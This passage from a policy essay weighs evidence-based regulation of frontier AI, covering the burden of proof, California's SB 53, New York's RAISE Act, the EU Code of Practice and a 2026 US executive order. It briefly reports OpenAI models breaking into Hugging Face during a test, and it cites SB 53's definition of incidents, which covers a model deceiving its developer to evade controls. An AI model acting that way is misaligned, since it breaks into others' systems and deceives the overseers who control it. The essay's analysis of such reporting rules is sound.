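Their best evidence for this step comes from the advice lawyers give companies. One legal guide warns that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible design flaw may create a document that later helps the other side win in court. A developer that looks for a danger and finds one can therefore be worse off than one that never looked. Requiring developers to investigate and keep records removes the advantage of not looking.

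Casper and colleagues are too quick to call the downside of misdirected paperwork "practically negligible". The Nimrod's safety case was paperwork too, and it reassured people who should have been worried. The documentation they list for companies also covers dangers far more than benefits, and a legislature considering a ban needs to know about both. But they have a good answer to the fear that reporting rules will lead to stricter ones. If that happens, it will be because the reports persuaded people, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

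The two groups disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both want testing, disclosure, incident reports and protection for outside researchers now. Casper and colleagues also objected that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. The 2025 version lists such ties and acknowledges that industries have used calls for evidence to justify inaction. The groups still disagree about whether a government may restrict models while the evidence is partial.

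### Tobacco, fossil fuels and ozone

In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking unless "reasonably positive evidence" supported it. In 1990, the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Casper and colleagues print both statements beside a passage from the letter against SB 1047, with the subjects blacked out, and invite readers to match each passage to its subject, which is quite hard to do.

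People can misuse the argument, as the resemblance shows, but that doesn't make it wrong about AI. Singer and the doctor disputed evidence that already existed. A year before the doctor testified, the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, after more than a decade of studies comparing smokers with nonsmokers. Climate scientists had published estimates of future warming for years before Singer wrote. In 2024, nobody had comparable evidence that AI had caused, or was about to cause, mass casualties.

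Damage to the ozone layer is a closer parallel. In 1974, two chemists predicted that gases used in spray cans would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The United States banned most of those sprays in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. So governments can reasonably act on a prediction. But in that case chemists could test the reactions in a laboratory and calculate the effect, and manufacturers had cheap substitutes for the gases. Nobody has an equally good theory of AI catastrophe or a cheap substitute for a frontier model. The ozone case therefore supports inexpensive precautions against AI risks much better than it supports a ban.

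The tobacco case is still an argument for disclosure. Hiscott notes that British American Tobacco concealed evidence of the dangers of smoking in the 1960s and 1970s. A law that opened the company's files would have helped even if Congress had not been ready to restrict cigarettes. Some leaders of AI companies, by contrast, warn loudly about their own products, but outsiders still need test records to judge whether those warnings are justified.

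### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Reports, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describe an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but one that waits for strong evidence may leave people unprotected when the danger arrives.

AI risks can develop faster than governments can legislate, as hacking shows. Bommasani and colleagues still called the evidence on AI-enabled hacking partial in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face and OpenAI had rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a law on frontier models, in June 2025, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. If the legislature had waited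 for the evidence of September 2026 and the law had then taken the same 18 months to come into force, it would have started in the spring of 2028.

New York's RAISE Act also shows the risk of legislating early. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but wrote that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature rewrote it within months. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the changes, which include a new definition of the companies covered and a cut in the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. New York corrected the law before any company had to obey it, but a mistake is harder to fix after companies have reorganized around a rule.

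Rules can also go out of date. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, then in two years a developer could match a model at today's limit with about 10²⁵ operations, and the law would not cover the new model.

Some politicians worry most about losing ground to other countries. In May 2026, President Trump declined to sign an early version of an order on AI testing because, according to PBS News' *Trump signs executive order*, he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. Regulation can erode that lead, but the effect is hard to estimate and depends heavily on the rule. Publishing a summary of test results takes days of staff time, while a licensing process could delay a product for months.

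An expiry date can make an early rule much less risky. Suppose a rule costs $2 billion a year, decisive evidence will arrive in two years, and there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. If it is real, going two years without the rule costs $60 billion, so waiting has an expected cost of $6 billion. Adopting the rule for two years costs only $4 billion. But if lawmakers can't repeal a mistaken rule for 20 years, there is a 90% chance of wasting another $36 billion, and waiting is much better. This invented example assumes that the rule works perfectly, but it shows that a government should consider how easily it can undo a rule as well as how likely the danger is.

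Transformer favors another way to act before the evidence is in: a law requiring each developer to have a safety framework and follow it. The government would not set the thresholds or precautions itself, because nobody yet knows enough to fix the details in law. People who disagree about whether a dangerous ability will ever appear can still agree on what to do if it does. But tests often can't settle whether a model has reached the threshold, as Anthropic found in biology, so the law would have to specify what happens when the results are unclear.

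### Who has to prove what

Whoever has the burden of proof has to supply the evidence, and loses if the evidence is inconclusive. For example, an American drug company that wants to sell a new drug has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), usually with clinical trials, that the drug is safe and effective. If the trials are inconclusive, the drug stays off the market.

A ladder maker can sell a ladder without anyone's permission. If the ladder collapses, the injured buyer can sue, but typically has to show that a defect more likely than not caused the fall. If nobody can tell whether the ladder was defective or the buyer put it on uneven ground, the maker pays nothing.

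Suppose everyone agrees that a new model has a 30% chance of being dangerous, but the developer can't prove that it's safe and a critic can't prove that it isn't. The model stays in the laboratory if the developer must prove safety, as with drugs, but goes on sale if the critic must prove danger, as with ladders. The evidence is the same in both cases, so a call for "evidence-based" policy is incomplete unless it specifies who loses when the evidence is unclear. That choice depends on which mistake would be worse, as in any case of inductive risk.

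Neither drug-style approval nor liability fits frontier models well. Drug trials test a stated use, which a general-purpose chatbot doesn't have. Liability applies only after the harm, and a company can't pay for a large enough catastrophe. If a company worth $50 billion causes $500 billion in damage, the victims will get back a tenth at most. If someone used a chatbot in an attack, the victims would also have to prove that the attacker needed its help.

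A law can also shift the burden of proof partway through a dispute. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) does this for whistleblowers. An employee who claims retaliation first has to show that reporting a danger more likely than not contributed to the company's action against them. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report. This is fair because the company has the records. California has not applied the idea to models, but a legislature could require the developer to prove safety once a test score reaches the indicative threshold. Anthropic's old policy of assuming the worst when it couldn't rule out a danger was a voluntary version of this.

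### What California and New York demand

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts, and SB 53, which became law in September 2025, follows their recommendations. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls its approach "very light-touch". Most of its duties fall on frontier model developers that have annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI sets its own threshold for severe harm higher, at thousands of people.

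These developers must publish and follow a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They must send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. From 2027, a state department will review new evidence each year and recommend whether to change which models and companies the law covers, which should help keep the law's limits up to date.

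SB 53 doesn't prescribe any test, capability threshold or level of confidence. A developer has to describe how it sets its thresholds, but the law doesn't require them to be adequate. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face the fine. Because a strict promise is easier to break than a vague one, the law gives companies some reason to write vague frameworks. OpenAI's framework under SB 53 is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework. Breaking a promise in the Preparedness Framework therefore probably wouldn't violate the company's duty to follow its SB 53 framework, although a misleading statement about the Preparedness Framework could still be illegal.

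More surprisingly, SB 53's incident rules leave out most near misses. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Most of the definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such behavior. The break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody and happened during a test, so SB 53 probably would not have required a report. Yet the break-in taught people more about AI risk than most benchmarks do. A law meant to generate evidence should collect near misses, as the aviation reporting system does.

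The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) copies most of this, including the definition of an incident. It requires developers to describe their frameworks "in detail" and to report incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) examines whether laws centered on disclosure are enough for catastrophic risks. Such laws aren't enough to stop a dangerous release, because a developer can disclose a large risk and release the model anyway. But they do give lawmakers some of the evidence needed to write a stricter law.

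### The European code and the American framework

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code goes further than the American state laws because signatories agree to decide, before going ahead, whether the remaining risk is acceptable with a safety margin. In OpenAI's version, the company writes down why it considers the risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. It won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is above a limit that OpenAI itself sets.

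The code also names risks that developers must assess, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but its legal framework now covers manipulation. The company describes its approach as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release will probably work better than testing beforehand. So a regulator can make a company pay attention to a risk that is hard to measure, even though the regulator can't supply a good test. This partly answers the worry that companies will track only what they can measure.

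Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told federal agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. By its own terms, the order can't be used to create a mandatory license. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights) points out that the order rejects an "FDA for AI" while building the benchmark that such an agency would need.

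Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, but the administration has withheld much more. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration finished the framework by its August deadline but would not disclose the contents or who had seen them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it later refused to produce key documents, despite an agreement that followed a public records lawsuit. Outsiders can't check whether the test measures real danger. The order's test also covers only hacking, so a model could be very dangerous in biology and never meet the definition.

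The framework may not be very voluntary either. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order created a licensing system in practice. It notes that the government withdrew public access to Anthropic's Fable over security fears and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few American companies. If that is right, developers bear roughly the same burden of proof as drug companies, but have no published standard to meet. California, by contrast, has made developers' duties public but has no power to stop a release.

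Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that negotiators on a Senate draft want to give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would do the same. Congress could reasonably prefer one national rule to fifty, but if it cancels the states' reporting duties without replacing them, it will have less evidence the next time it has to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.
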